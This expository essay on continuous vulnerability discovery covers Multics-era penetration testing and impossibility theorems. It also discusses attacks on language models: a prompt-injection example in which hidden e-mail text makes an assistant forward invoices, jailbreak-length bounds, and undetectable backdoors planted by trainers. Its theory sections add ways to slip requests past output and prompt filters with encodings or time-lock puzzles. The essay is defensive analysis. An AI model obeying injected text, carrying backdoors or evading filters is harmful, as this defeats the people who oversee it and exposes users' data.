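# Continuous Vulnerability Discovery as a Defence When Perfect Security Is Unattainable

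## What continuous vulnerability discovery is, and the argument for it

Continuous vulnerability discovery means searching a system for security flaws throughout its working life and reporting each one to someone who can fix it. The defender hopes to find each flaw before an attacker does. Software makers, governments and artificial intelligence (AI) developers pay for these searches because none of them expects to build a complex system without flaws. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a condition in a system that lets someone break its security policy, which sets out who may read, change or use what. An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability.

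### Two flaws from beginning to end

The operating system Multics is an early and well-recorded case. Its designers conceived it in 1965 as a utility, one large computer shared by many people who might have conflicting interests, so security was a goal from the start. When a user's program asked for data, Multics checked that the user had a right to it and then carried out the request. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, described how a program could change its request after the check and have Multics carry out the changed one. The programmers had introduced this flaw unintentionally by taking a shortcut to make the system faster.

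Roger Schell, an Air Force officer, belonged to a "tiger team", a group ordered to break into computer systems. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) divided the work on each flaw into three parts. Identification meant locating the flaw, mostly by reading listings of the system's code. Confirmation meant using it, however crudely, to get at information without authorisation, and exploitation meant writing commands that made the flaw convenient to use. According to *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002), the team debugged its programs on an Air Force machine before attacking the Multics system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At a meeting at Honeywell, the manufacturer, the evaluators handed one of the Multics developers his own password on a slip of paper.

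Honeywell's new computer, the 6180, corrected every implementation flaw that the team had reported. But a repair protects a site only after the site installs it. The Multics group at MIT kept a list of reported holes that it had verified but that had not yet been closed at MIT. Saltzer (1974) sent *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* to nineteen people, including Schell.

A patch, or fix, removes a flaw. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) defines a mitigation as a measure that leaves the vulnerable code in place and reduces the harm, for instance by filtering the traffic that reaches it. The exposure window is the time during which someone can exploit the flaw on a system that still lacks the fix, and a zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix. Many flaws get a number in a public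 catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which opened in 1999 and held about 140,000 entries by August 2020. When American regulations tell a federal agency to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means that the flaw has a CVE entry (Spring et al., 2020).

A flaw in a language model goes through the same stages, though the boundaries between them are less clear. Suppose a company offers an assistant that reads a user's e-mail and answers questions about it. A stranger sends the user a message containing an instruction, in invisible text, to forward the user's latest invoices, and the assistant does so. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads so that the model follows them. The flaw came from training rather than from a programmer's short cut. The model learned to act on instructions but did not learn to reliably tell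 the user's from a stranger's.

A tester could discover this by sending such messages, but it is less clear whether to report it to the company behind the assistant or the developer of the underlying model. In 2020, Spring and colleagues saw no clear line of communication between the researchers who published attacks on learned models and the people who ran systems containing them. As a thought experiment, they asked what would change if such flaws got CVE numbers. The existing arrangements worked well for ordinary programming mistakes in machine-learning libraries, but included no settled way to handle a weakness in the learning algorithm or the trained model.

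The two cases differ most in the repair, because the model's developer has no faulty line of code to delete. The developer can put a filter in front of the model, which is a mitigation, or train the model further on examples of the attack, which may stop the tester's messages but not reworded versions of them. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, April 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier thought it unclear whether anyone would ever solve prompt injection. Installing a fix can be easier than it was for Honeywell, because if the model runs on the developer's own servers, one update reaches every user at once.

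### Audits and standing searches

The Air Force's evaluation of Multics was a one-off audit, run from March 1972 to June 1973 on a machine that Honeywell was about to replace. Karger and Schell did not try to find more than one flaw in each area of security, and they left whole parts of the system, such as input and output, unexamined. An audit of this kind describes one version at one time, whereas in continuous discovery people keep searching as the system changes and track each flaw until it is fixed. MIT's list tracked flaws in this way, but its compilers collected what people happened to report and did not organise a search themselves.

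Searchers combine several methods:

- In code review, people other than the author read the code and look for mistakes.
- Static analysis uses a program that examines code without running it and flags patterns that tend to be unsafe.
- Fuzzing runs a program on very many generated inputs and watches for failures.
- In penetration testing, hired specialists try to break into a particular system and report how they did it.
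- A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws.
- Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail as an attacker would, and developers of language models use the term for their own adversarial tests.
- AI systems that read code can now look for flaws, and in some cases write the exploit or the patch as well.

### The argument from the attacker's costs

Marcel Böhme, who leads a software security group at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, argued for continuous vulnerability discovery in a 2025 essay. He starts from the claim that nobody can guarantee that a software system is secure. Formal proofs show that no general procedure can determine this for every program, and Böhme gives two further, practical reasons.

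Perfect security is unattainable for two reasons. The first is that defenders do not know every property their system needs. Processors run faster by guessing which instructions they will need and running them early. This seemed only to improve performance until someone thinking about security noticed that small differences in timing could reveal secret keys. The second is that any model of a system differs from the system itself. A proof that a program is correct relies on assumptions about the compiler and the hardware. In 2023 a researcher disclosed a flaw in a class of AMD processors that leaked data between virtual machines, and a formally verified program running on one of those processors would have leaked data too.

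Böhme treats security as a quantity, measured by the resources an attacker must spend to succeed, so a system that can never be perfectly secure can still become more secure. His example is a phone maker whose customers keep breaking the restrictions on their phones. The first break comes within two weeks of release, the maker patches it, another follows some months later, and this goes on for two decades. Over that period, the maker's countermeasures have increased the resources needed for each new break, even though a list of the breaks alone looks like a record of failure. A foothold that once completed the attack now only begins a year of further work.

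The number of known flaws is therefore a poor guide to security. A product that nobody attacks will have no recorded flaws, however insecure it is, and a system with many CVE entries may be much safer than a system with none. The only reliable way to judge a defence's strength is to see what happens when capable people with a good reason to break it try to do so. Where too few people have such a reason, a bug bounty can provide one. If a company offers a large sum and nobody collects it, Böhme infers that breaking the system costs at least that much. This inference is a little generous because it assumes that skilled people know of the offer, spend time on it, and would not rather sell to somebody who pays more.

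Each successful attack is then a counterexample to the claim that the defences suffice. Böhme argues that the defender should not only fix the flaw but also ask why the existing tools missed it, and extend them to catch the most general version of it. Repeating this often enough brings the system towards a point where nobody can find another counterexample at reasonable cost.

### The objection to "penetrate and patch"

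The oldest objection to continuous vulnerability discovery comes from people who were very good at breaking into computers. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), the consultant James Anderson wrote up the findings of a US Air Force panel on computers that hold secrets at several levels of classification. He argued that a system not designed for security from the start had little chance of becoming secure later. He also doubted the worth of tiger teams, which tried to break into systems to find their flaws. Their results depended on who was on the team, and repairing the flaws they found gave no assurance that they had found them all. If a team failed to get in, one could conclude only that the system's security was "unknown", and he knew of no team that had failed.

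Two years later Karger and Schell repeated the point after breaking into Multics, which they nonetheless judged significantly more secure than its commercial rivals. Schell's article of 1979 has the fullest version, in which he calls the whole activity a "treadmill". New testers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could. Flaws came from human oversight on a hard design problem, so the repairs were likely to contain oversights too. The contest was also lopsided, because the designer had to find every hole and the enemy needed only one. Deliberate sabotage made matters worse: the team planted a secret entrance of fewer than ten instructions in a system of about 100,000, and Honeywell could not find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked. (An audit at a General Motors site did turn up a planted entrance about a year after the report came out,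 by way of an odd error message, so persistence was not quite futile.)

Schell's alternative was the security kernel, a small piece of software and hardware through which every access to data must pass. Anderson's panel had already required that such a mechanism be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to be proved correct. Software outside the kernel could then contain any number of bugs without compromising security. In August 1976 the Air Force ended its programme to build one.

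Later critics made the same complaint about commercial software. *Testing for security during development* (McGraw 1998) urged companies to abandon penetrate-and-patch, in which they sent in tiger teams after release and then repaired only the holes those teams had used. *Building Secure Software* (McGraw 2002) added that security cannot be bolted onto a product. In *The Network Police Blotter*, the firewall designer Marcus Ranum (2000) dismissed the cycle of finding and fixing bugs as "kludging your way into heaven".

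Böhme's essay contains a reply to these critics, though he does not name them. He agrees that secure design should come first and considers it the most effective approach. But his imagined developers have already used safer programming languages, modelled the threats and formally verified the critical components, and attackers still find a way through. On this view, vulnerability discovery finds the flaws that remain after secure design, and designers use the findings to improve their tools and rules.

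The history of Multics supports both sides. In 2002, Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows in its published record of flaws. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the space it has reserved, were among the most common ways to break into other systems. The designers of Multics had largely prevented them by their choice of programming language and hardware, and no amount of patching would have done that with as little effort. Yet a small team with modest resources broke into Multics, even though security had been one of its goals since 1965. The kernel's record is harder to judge. When Schell told a conference panel in 2013 that the techniques of the 1980s had produced bug-free software, a fellow panelist replied in Cryptosmith's *The "Bug-Free Software" fallacy* (2013) that such software was merely too hard to patch, and relied on physical security and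 careful procedures around it.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a search for vulnerabilities needs to show. Anderson's panel needed a guarantee that an enemy agent with an account on the machine could not read secret files, and a failed attack does not guarantee that. A phone maker wants to know whether breaking its product has become too expensive to be worthwhile, and a year of well-paid attempts that all fail is real evidence that it has.

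### What the step from "insecure" to "keep searching" requires

Even if no system is perfectly secure, it does not follow that anyone should keep searching for vulnerabilities. The Air Force accepted that its existing computers could not be made perfectly secure, and mostly responded by giving each level of classified information its own machine or clearing every user for everything. Searching also does not make a system perfectly secure. If there is always another flaw, removing one helps only where an attacker would otherwise have used it and where the removal does not weaken security more than it strengthens it. Whether this holds depends on four conditions, all matters of degree.

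Rediscovery happens when two parties independently find the same flaw. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and the defender fixes ten. An attacker who already knows one of the thousand has a 99 per cent chance of still being able to use it afterwards. Searching is worthwhile only if both sides tend to find the same flaws, either because few are left or because some are much easier to find than others. Schell's observation that new teams find new holes is evidence against such overlap. But it comes from 1970s systems that were broken into within hours or days, where flaws were plentiful. In April 2026 Schneier still listed the number of flaws and how easy they are to find among the unknowns that will decide the contest between attackers and defenders.

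Depletion means that the number of flaws falls because fixes remove them faster than changes to the system add them. A team that removes 100 flaws a year from a product that gains 150 does some good, but the product still has more flaws each year. The number of reported flaws is not enough to tell whether the total is rising or falling. For example, the rise in reports in 2026 could reflect worse software or more intensive searching.

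For continuous discovery to work as a defence, fixes must reach the systems in use before attacks do. *Vulnerability Research*, a University of Maryland page, reports that a panel at a 1998 security conference concluded that "penetrate and patch" was the state of the art. The page suggests that prompt patching could give reasonable security, but that patches were usually installed late. Ranum made the same complaint in 2000 and hoped for software that would update itself overnight, though he worried that vendors would then stop bothering to get a release right. Some delay is reasonable, since large organisations test an update first in case it breaks something they depend on. Some devices cannot be patched at all, and publishing a flaw in them may leave their owners worse off, since attackers can read the announcement too.

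A fix must close a flaw without opening another. After Honeywell had corrected everything on the tiger team's list of Multics flaws, the evaluators went to its Phoenix plant and broke into the new computer through a flaw that the corrections had introduced. Schneier doubts that AI systems will patch flaws as easily as they find them, because a repair often takes broader testing and a better understanding of the whole system. If he is right, better searching will at first lengthen the queue of known flaws awaiting repair.

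## Theory: why no software or learned model can be shown free of flaws

Theorems limit what anyone can prove about the security of software and of learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data. The limits for software go back to the 1950s and concern general methods of checking. Those for learned models are newer and depend on narrower assumptions. None of these limits rules out a proof that a particular program meets a stated requirement, so the broader claim that no system can be shown free of flaws needs practical arguments as well as theorems.

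### What a checker cannot decide

Most security requirements are semantic properties, which concern what a program does when it runs, such as whether it ever prints a stored password. Syntactic properties concern the program's text, such as whether it contains a particular command. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no checking program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given semantic property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

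The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for password leaks. To learn whether a program P finishes, they could write a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation, discards its output and then prints the password. The new program leaks the password exactly when P finishes, so the checker cannot exist, because it would solve Turing's problem.

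Cohen (1987) similarly argued in *Computer Viruses* that defence against viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs, is infeasible in large classes of systems. His proof that no procedure can always tell whether a program is a virus, which *Cure of Computer Viruses* gives as a few lines of code, starts by assuming that such a procedure, D, exists. A programmer can then write a program that begins by running D on itself. If D answers "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D answers "not a virus", the program infects other programs, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases.

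The programmer has to know detector D before writing the program that defeats it. For any given detector, the proof constructs a program that the detector misclassifies, but another detector might classify that program correctly. The proof therefore doesn't show how well a detector does on the viruses people actually write. Evans (2017) concluded in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", and recommended redefining the problem and looking for methods that work well in practice, even if nothing can work in theory.

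One such redefinition allows false alarms but not missed flaws. A checker that raises an alarm whenever it cannot rule out a leak will never miss one, but it will also flag harmless programs, which programmers can rewrite until they pass. Compilers for memory-safe languages work this way, rejecting some correct programs along with the faulty ones. A cautious virus checker would likewise flag Cohen's program because it contains code for infecting other programs, and few users would mind the false alarm.

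Rice's theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that it does not strictly apply to real ones. A machine with finite memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so in principle one could follow it until it does. But a program with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with nearly 2,500 digits. The paper cites malware detection as evidence that a general method remains hard to build even where the theorem does not apply.

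### Unknown requirements and the modelling gap

An engineer can avoid these limits by verifying a single program, but the proof depends on a list of properties the program must have and a description of the machine that will run it. Either can be wrong, which is why Böhme doubts that any guarantee covers a whole system.

The timing leaks from speculative execution showed that the list was missing a requirement, that code handling a secret key take the same time whatever the key is. Defenders then had to decide how to enforce it. They could switch off speculative execution, count how often the processor finds data in its fast memory, or forbid every optimisation that depends on the data. Each measure enforces a specific version of the general requirement, so an attacker can look for a violation that it misses.

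The modelling gap is the difference between a real system and the description of it that a proof uses. Zenbleed, a 2023 flaw in AMD's Zen 2 processors, shows how small the gap can be. It occurred only when the processor merged registers (its small internal stores), renamed one of them and wrongly guessed that it should clear part of them, all within a precise window of time. Data from ordinary operations, such as copying memory or comparing strings, then leaked. Any proof about the program remained valid, but only for a processor that did not leak. In another attack, RowHammer, repeated access to certain rows of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows, so a program's data changes although no instruction wrote to it.

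### What verification achieved in seL4

The best-known success of formal verification is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. With only about 8,700 lines of C, seL4 comes close to what Anderson's panel wanted in 1972, a mechanism small enough to prove correct. In 2009 a team in Sydney led by Gerwin Klein completed a proof that the C code does what a mathematical specification of the kernel requires. They wrote it in the proof assistant Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof.

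The proof rules out buffer overflows and several other common kinds of flaw in the kernel's C code, for every possible input. Testing cannot do that, because finding no overflow in the inputs tested tells us little about the rest. Later proofs showed that the kernel stops one program from altering or reading another's data without permission. For some processors, the team also proved that the compiled machine code matches the C.

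The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and several hundred lines of low-level assembly code all worked correctly. Later work removed the compiler from that list on some processors. The proofs did not cover timing leaks, so a flaw like Zenbleed or a speculative-execution attack would not contradict them. Attackers do best to target the proofs' assumptions or the unverified software running on top of seL4.

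Most other software has not been formally verified because the work takes too much labour. The seL4 project took about 20 person-years, including the development of its tools and methods. Language models became much better at writing formal proofs during 2025 and 2026, which could reduce the labour considerably. A proof assistant checks a machine's proof the same way as a person's, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. However, a model cannot supply a requirement that nobody has thought of, and a better proof does not remove the differences between the assumed processor and the real one. A developer who also lets a model write the specification may get a valid proof of the wrong statement. People therefore still have to read the specification carefully, and the specification for a web browser could be very long.

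### Learned models have no full specification

Developers train a model to recognise cats because nobody can write down precisely what makes something a photograph of a cat. For the same reason, they have no full specification to verify the model against. Learning theory instead shows that, given enough training examples, a learned function's average error on data from the same distribution will probably be close to the lowest that its family of functions can achieve (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016, *SoK*).

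This guarantee is of little use against an attacker, who can choose inputs that practically never occur in the data. A model can score 100 per cent on its tests and still be wrong on those inputs. Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks on learned models to this kind of mismatch between the training data and the data the model receives in use.

Researchers can verify narrower properties, for example that no change below a certain size alters the label a model gives a particular image. But Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) noted in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that the certified defences of the time considered only training images, and that the robustness often did not carry over to new ones. For language models, it is hard even to state the property to be verified. Each of the proofs about them below assumes a standard for which outputs are harmful, such as a score for every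 sentence or a list of permitted texts, but no developer has such a standard.

### Inputs that bring out the wrong behaviour

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Shafahi and colleagues asked whether every classifier must have them, because new attacks had quickly broken most proposed defences. They treated an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, and a classifier as a way of dividing that space into regions, one for each label.

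Their simplest theorem places the images on the surface of a sphere. It relies on a geometric fact: if a set covers at least half of a sphere with many dimensions, nearly every point of the sphere lies a short step away from it. Take a label that covers at most half of the sphere. The other labels cover at least half, so nearly every point with the first label is a short step from a point with a different one. A random image from that class is then either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

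1 − V × √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

Here n is the number of dimensions, and V measures how tightly the images of the class cluster and equals 1 if they are spread evenly over the sphere. With 1,001 dimensions and a step of 0.1, about a sixteenth of the way from pole to equator, the formula gives 99.6 per cent for evenly spread images. If V is 237 or more, it gives zero or less, which is uninformative.

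The result covers every possible classifier, including future ones, provided that V is not too large. Real images cluster strongly because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of clustering on two sets of images, each with ten classes. One set contained handwritten digits, enlarged to 3,136 dimensions by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, and the other contained small colour photographs with 3,072 dimensions. The photographs were far easier to attack, whether or not the classifier was trained on adversarial examples. The researchers attributed this to the photographs' greater complexity, since the two sets had almost the same number of dimensions.

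They concluded that their own question was "ill-posed". The limit depends on the data, on how much the attacker may change and on how the change is measured, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, their main bound often gives no information if the attacker may change every pixel but only slightly. The theorem does not apply to a classifier that can answer "I don't know", although an attacker can then alter images so that they get that answer. Adversarial examples may also exist but be too hard to find. The theorem counts any change of label within distance ε, even when a person would agree that the picture now shows something else, so it would apply even to a classifier that was always right.

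Later work has applied the same geometry to particular kinds of network. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks (2025)* proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, when their weights are random. These networks are untrained, so the proof does not settle what happens after training.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied language models that developers have trained to behave well. They described such a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. The ill-behaved source has a small starting weight α. Text that is typical of the ill-behaved source and unlikely from the other one raises that weight, much as a few sentences of legal jargon make further jargon more likely. On average each such sentence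 multiplies the odds in favour of the ill-behaved source by at least e^β, where β measures how easy it is to tell the two sources apart. Their main theorem states that a prompt of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is enough to make the whole model behave within ε of the ill-behaved source, on a scale from −1 to +1.

This result is worrying because the length of the prompt an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. If α is about one in 485 million, then log 1/α is 20, and with β = 5 and ε = 0.1, five sentences suffice. These values of α and β lie in the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for models of the LLaMA family. Adding a fixed instruction to behave well, or generating several answers and choosing the best, lengthens the prompt needed but does not prevent the attack. Wolf and colleagues also trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used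 its sentences as prompts for the original. The original began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, and an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They found that β was five times smaller for the model before its safety training, and conjectured that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

The theorem requires the ill-behaved source to remain ill-behaved whatever the prompt, and to remain distinguishable from the other source however long the text becomes. A language model gives almost every string of words some tiny probability, so training is unlikely to reduce α to exactly zero. It is much less clear that the remainder forms one coherent source that no prompt can improve. Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, and the disagreeable copy was only a stand-in for the ill-behaved one. The proof also assumes fixed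 weights and a score for every sentence, and it does not cover methods that intervene inside the model while it is writing. Wolf and colleagues noted that limiting the length of prompts could in theory protect a well-trained model.

### Backdoors that no test can find

A dishonest trainer can also plant flaws deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model, then charges applicants to tell them how to change a few digits of their application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan.

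Their first construction works for any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature check to the finished model, which then gives whatever answer the trainer wants on any input carrying a valid signature. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original amounts to forging a signature, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible. The bank will therefore see a normal model however many tests it runs.

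A second construction works even against a customer who inspects the model's weights and training data. The trainer runs the agreed training method on the agreed data, but replaces the initial random numbers with numbers that look random and contain a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for one method that learns from random features and for networks with a single hidden layer. They left open whether it extends to other popular training methods.

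These proofs also limit what anyone can certify about robustness. Even if a training method, used honestly, always produces classifiers without adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer who can plant an undetectable backdoor in it may give the customer a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example. No efficient test will distinguish that classifier from the robust one.

A customer can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. She could demand proof that the trainer followed the method correctly, but she must also control the random numbers used in training. Such proof does not help if she hired the trainer for its expertise as well as its computers. She could train the model a little further, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature backdoors can survive this. Adding random noise to each input works if she knows how much the backdoor changes an input, although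 a trainer who knows about the noise can design the backdoor to withstand it.

The result does not imply that honestly trained models contain backdoors. Where someone has planted one, other attackers have the same difficulty finding it as the bank's testers. With the signature construction, even someone who has seen altered inputs cannot make a new one, so only the holder of the key can use the flaw. The situation resembles the entrances that the Air Force team planted in Multics, except that an auditor eventually found one of those.

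### Filters around a model

Many developers use a separate filter to reject dangerous prompts before they reach a model, or dangerous answers before they reach the user. Glukhov and colleagues proved a limit on filters that check answers. They assume that the model can apply any encoding a user describes, and that if a text is forbidden, so is any encoded version the recipient can decode, a principle they call invariance. Under these assumptions, a filter that reads only the answers must either permit everything or forbid everything.

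The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others. Pairing equal numbers of each gives an encoding that turns each chosen forbidden text into a permitted one. If the model outputs one of these permitted texts, the text may be an encoded forbidden one that the user may know how to decode. By the invariance principle, the filter should have forbidden it.

This pairing is a lookup table, and a user who could write it down would already have the forbidden texts. Real attackers need an encoding that works without such knowledge, such as shifting every letter by three places or using proper encryption. Language models make mistakes with complicated encodings, although Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model with access to a code interpreter may not. The theorem also covers only a filter that does not know the encoding and must never let a forbidden text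 through. A filter that reads the conversation can look for the encoding instructions, and one that tolerates errors can block anything that looks scrambled, though it will also refuse some legitimate users.

Glukhov and colleagues describe another attack that needs no encoding. A user asks for several harmless pieces of code in separate conversations, then assembles them into ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each piece is permissible, so a better judge of single answers would not help. They conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

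*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a filter has less computing power than the model it guards, as is usually the case in practice. According to *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), filters have to accept or reject text quickly on a fairly shallow analysis, while the model may reason at length. Ball and colleagues add that a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of how to make the filter itself safe.

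Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can solve, but only by working on it for a set amount of time. The solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by some n. With n = 77 and a starting number of 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Somebody who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. The remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 60 steps, and ten squarings of 2 give 2^1024. Since 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 60, the answer is 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use an n so large that nobody can find its factors, and the person who made the puzzle keeps them secret.

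The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to such a puzzle as the key. To disguise it, the attacker uses a program that generates innocent prompts by choosing each word with random numbers. The attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request, which look equally random, so the resulting prompt reads like any other innocent prompt. The model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model has no time to solve the puzzle, and without the answer it cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

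Ball and colleagues built the model in this proof to behave this way, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. An ordinary model does not recover the random numbers behind a prompt, and if an attacker openly asked it to solve a puzzle and obey the result, the filter could refuse the request on sight. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have turned into real attacks before, and cite the 2016 theft of over 60 million dollars through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once seemed theoretical. That example shows that this can happen, but not how often.

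Ball and colleagues also proved that any model has a variant whose answers count as harmful but look the same as the original's to every efficient filter, even one with more computing power than the model. The definition of harm is artificial here. An answer is harmful if it conceals a puzzle whose solution is harmful, and the puzzle takes so long that no efficient reader could solve it either. The theorems support the claim that no method of building external filters works for every model, which is weaker than Ball and colleagues' conclusion that such filters cannot make a model safe. A filter may still give a good deal of protection to a developer who knows that the model was not built to cooperate with attackers.

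### Which results hold for every system

The theorems differ in what they cover and in what a defender would have to change to escape them.

| Result | Covers | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | Every general checker of program behaviour | Unlimited memory, and a checker that must always be right |
| Cohen | Every exact virus detector | An attacker who can build a program around the detector |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Every classifier, for some kinds of data | Classes that do not cluster too tightly |
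| Wolf and colleagues | Every language model that splits into two suitable sources | An ill-behaved source that no prompt improves |
| Glukhov and colleagues | Every model that can apply any encoding | A filter that does not know the encoding and may never miss |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, tests only | Every model from a dishonest trainer | Signatures that nobody can forge |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, full inspection | Two simple kinds of network | Hard problems from cryptography |
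| Ball and colleagues, prompt filters | Some specially built models | Time-lock puzzles, and a filter much faster than the model |

None of the theorems covers every system in use. The two practical arguments come closest, one about requirements that nobody has thought of and the other about differences between a model of a system and the system itself. Both apply to verified kernels and chatbots, but they are generalisations from experience, and nobody has proved that every system has an exploitable flaw of either kind.

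The two groups of theorems also differ in where they place the problem. The theorems of Rice and Cohen limit the checker. The program itself may be sound, and once engineers have verified it, no further search will find a violation of the specification unless one of the assumptions fails. The theorems of Shafahi and of Wolf, where their assumptions hold, place the weakness in the model itself. Retraining a classifier on the adversarial examples that testers found produces a different classifier to which the theorem still applies, so repairs may make attacks harder without ever removing every flaw. A defence based on finding and fixing flaws therefore starts from a worse position with these models than with software.

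With both software and learned models, a defender can gain certainty by giving up generality. Programmers can keep to a restricted style that a cautious checker accepts, or make the critical part as small as seL4. For language models, Glukhov and colleagues describe a comparable measure that limits the model to inputs and outputs the developer has approved in advance. Such a model would return nothing unexpected, but it would lose much of what people use language models for.

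## Theory: when searching for flaws makes a system safer

Searching for flaws is worthwhile only if attackers tend to find the same ones, and one well-known calculation suggests that they usually do not.

### Many rare bugs and one attacker

The calculation comes from Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University. (James Anderson, who wrote up the Air Force panel's findings in 1972, is a different person.) In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), he imagined a large product, such as Windows 2000, with 1,000,000 bugs. A tester would need 1,000,000,000 hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into the British Army's computer to get a list of informers in Belfast. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has to find the bugs before Paddy does. With the source code, dozens of PhDs and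 help from allied governments, he can do 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

With a million bugs that each turn up once in a billion hours, a tester finds some bug about every 1,000 hours. Paddy therefore finds one bug in a year and Brian finds 10,000. But Brian's 10,000 are only 1 per cent of the total, so there is a 99 per cent chance that Paddy's bug is not among them. (The 2001 paper has 100,000 finds and 10 per cent, which do not follow from its own figures. The same example in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2001), has 10,000 and 1 per cent. He later recalled in *Security Economics* that he had put the paper together from material for that book.)

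Brian does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy and still loses, because Paddy can use any bug, while Brian has to find the particular one that Paddy found. At his rate of testing, Brian would need about 69 years to have an even chance of finding it.

In the 2008 edition of *System Evaluation and Assurance*, Anderson gives the defender 50,000 computer science graduates and 100,000,000 hours a year, and writes that the defender will find the attacker's bug after ten years, by which time the attacker will have found nine more. That is a little optimistic, since a random search of that length has only a 63 per cent chance of finding any given bug. Even if the manufacturer repairs every bug the defender reports, all customers install the repairs at once, and nobody adds new bugs, the attacker's stock of unrepaired bugs grows for ten years, to between three and four, and drops below one only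 in about the thirty-sixth year.

Anderson considered three ways out of this trap. The first, that perhaps only 1 per cent of the bugs matter for security, does little to help, because Paddy then needs only 100 volunteers, or some friends to swap bugs with. The second is that a single measure may remove many bugs at once. If half of them are stack overflows, a kind of buffer overflow, a new compiler might remove them all. The third is for the developers to make the security-critical part small enough to find every bug in it, as the seL4 team later did. Anderson doubted that commercial vendors would do this soon, since it would make life harder for the people who write applications for their systems.

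### Sparse and dense flaws

In Anderson's example all the bugs are equally hard to find. An invented example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and the defender removes 200 of them. If attackers are equally likely to find any flaw, the defender has prevented 20 per cent of their finds. Now suppose that 100 of the flaws are easy to find and account for 80 per cent of what attackers find, and that the defender removes 90 of these and 110 of the others. This prevents 90 per cent of the easy finds, which is 72 per cent of the total, and about 12 per cent of the hard ones, which is a little over 2 per cent of the total. Together these make about 74 per cent.

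| What the defender removes | Attackers' finds forestalled | Time an attacker now needs for a working flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 200 of 1,000 equally easy flaws | 20% | 1.25 times as long |
| 90 easy and 110 hard flaws | 74% | 3.9 times as long |
| 10 easy and 190 hard flaws | 12% | 1.1 times as long |

The last row describes a defender who works just as hard but looks where attackers do not. Such a defender does worse than one who picks flaws at random.

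Security people frame this question as whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Dan Geer, then chief security officer of In-Q-Tel, an investment fund that serves the American intelligence agencies, discussed it in a 2014 keynote at the Black Hat conference and credited Bruce Schneier with asking it. Fixing one flaw is a real improvement if a system has six, but makes no measurable difference if it has six thousand. Geer proposed that the US government buy every vulnerability on the market, at ten times any competing bid, and publish them all. He accepted that this would waste money if flaws were dense, but he believed they were scarce enough for it to work.

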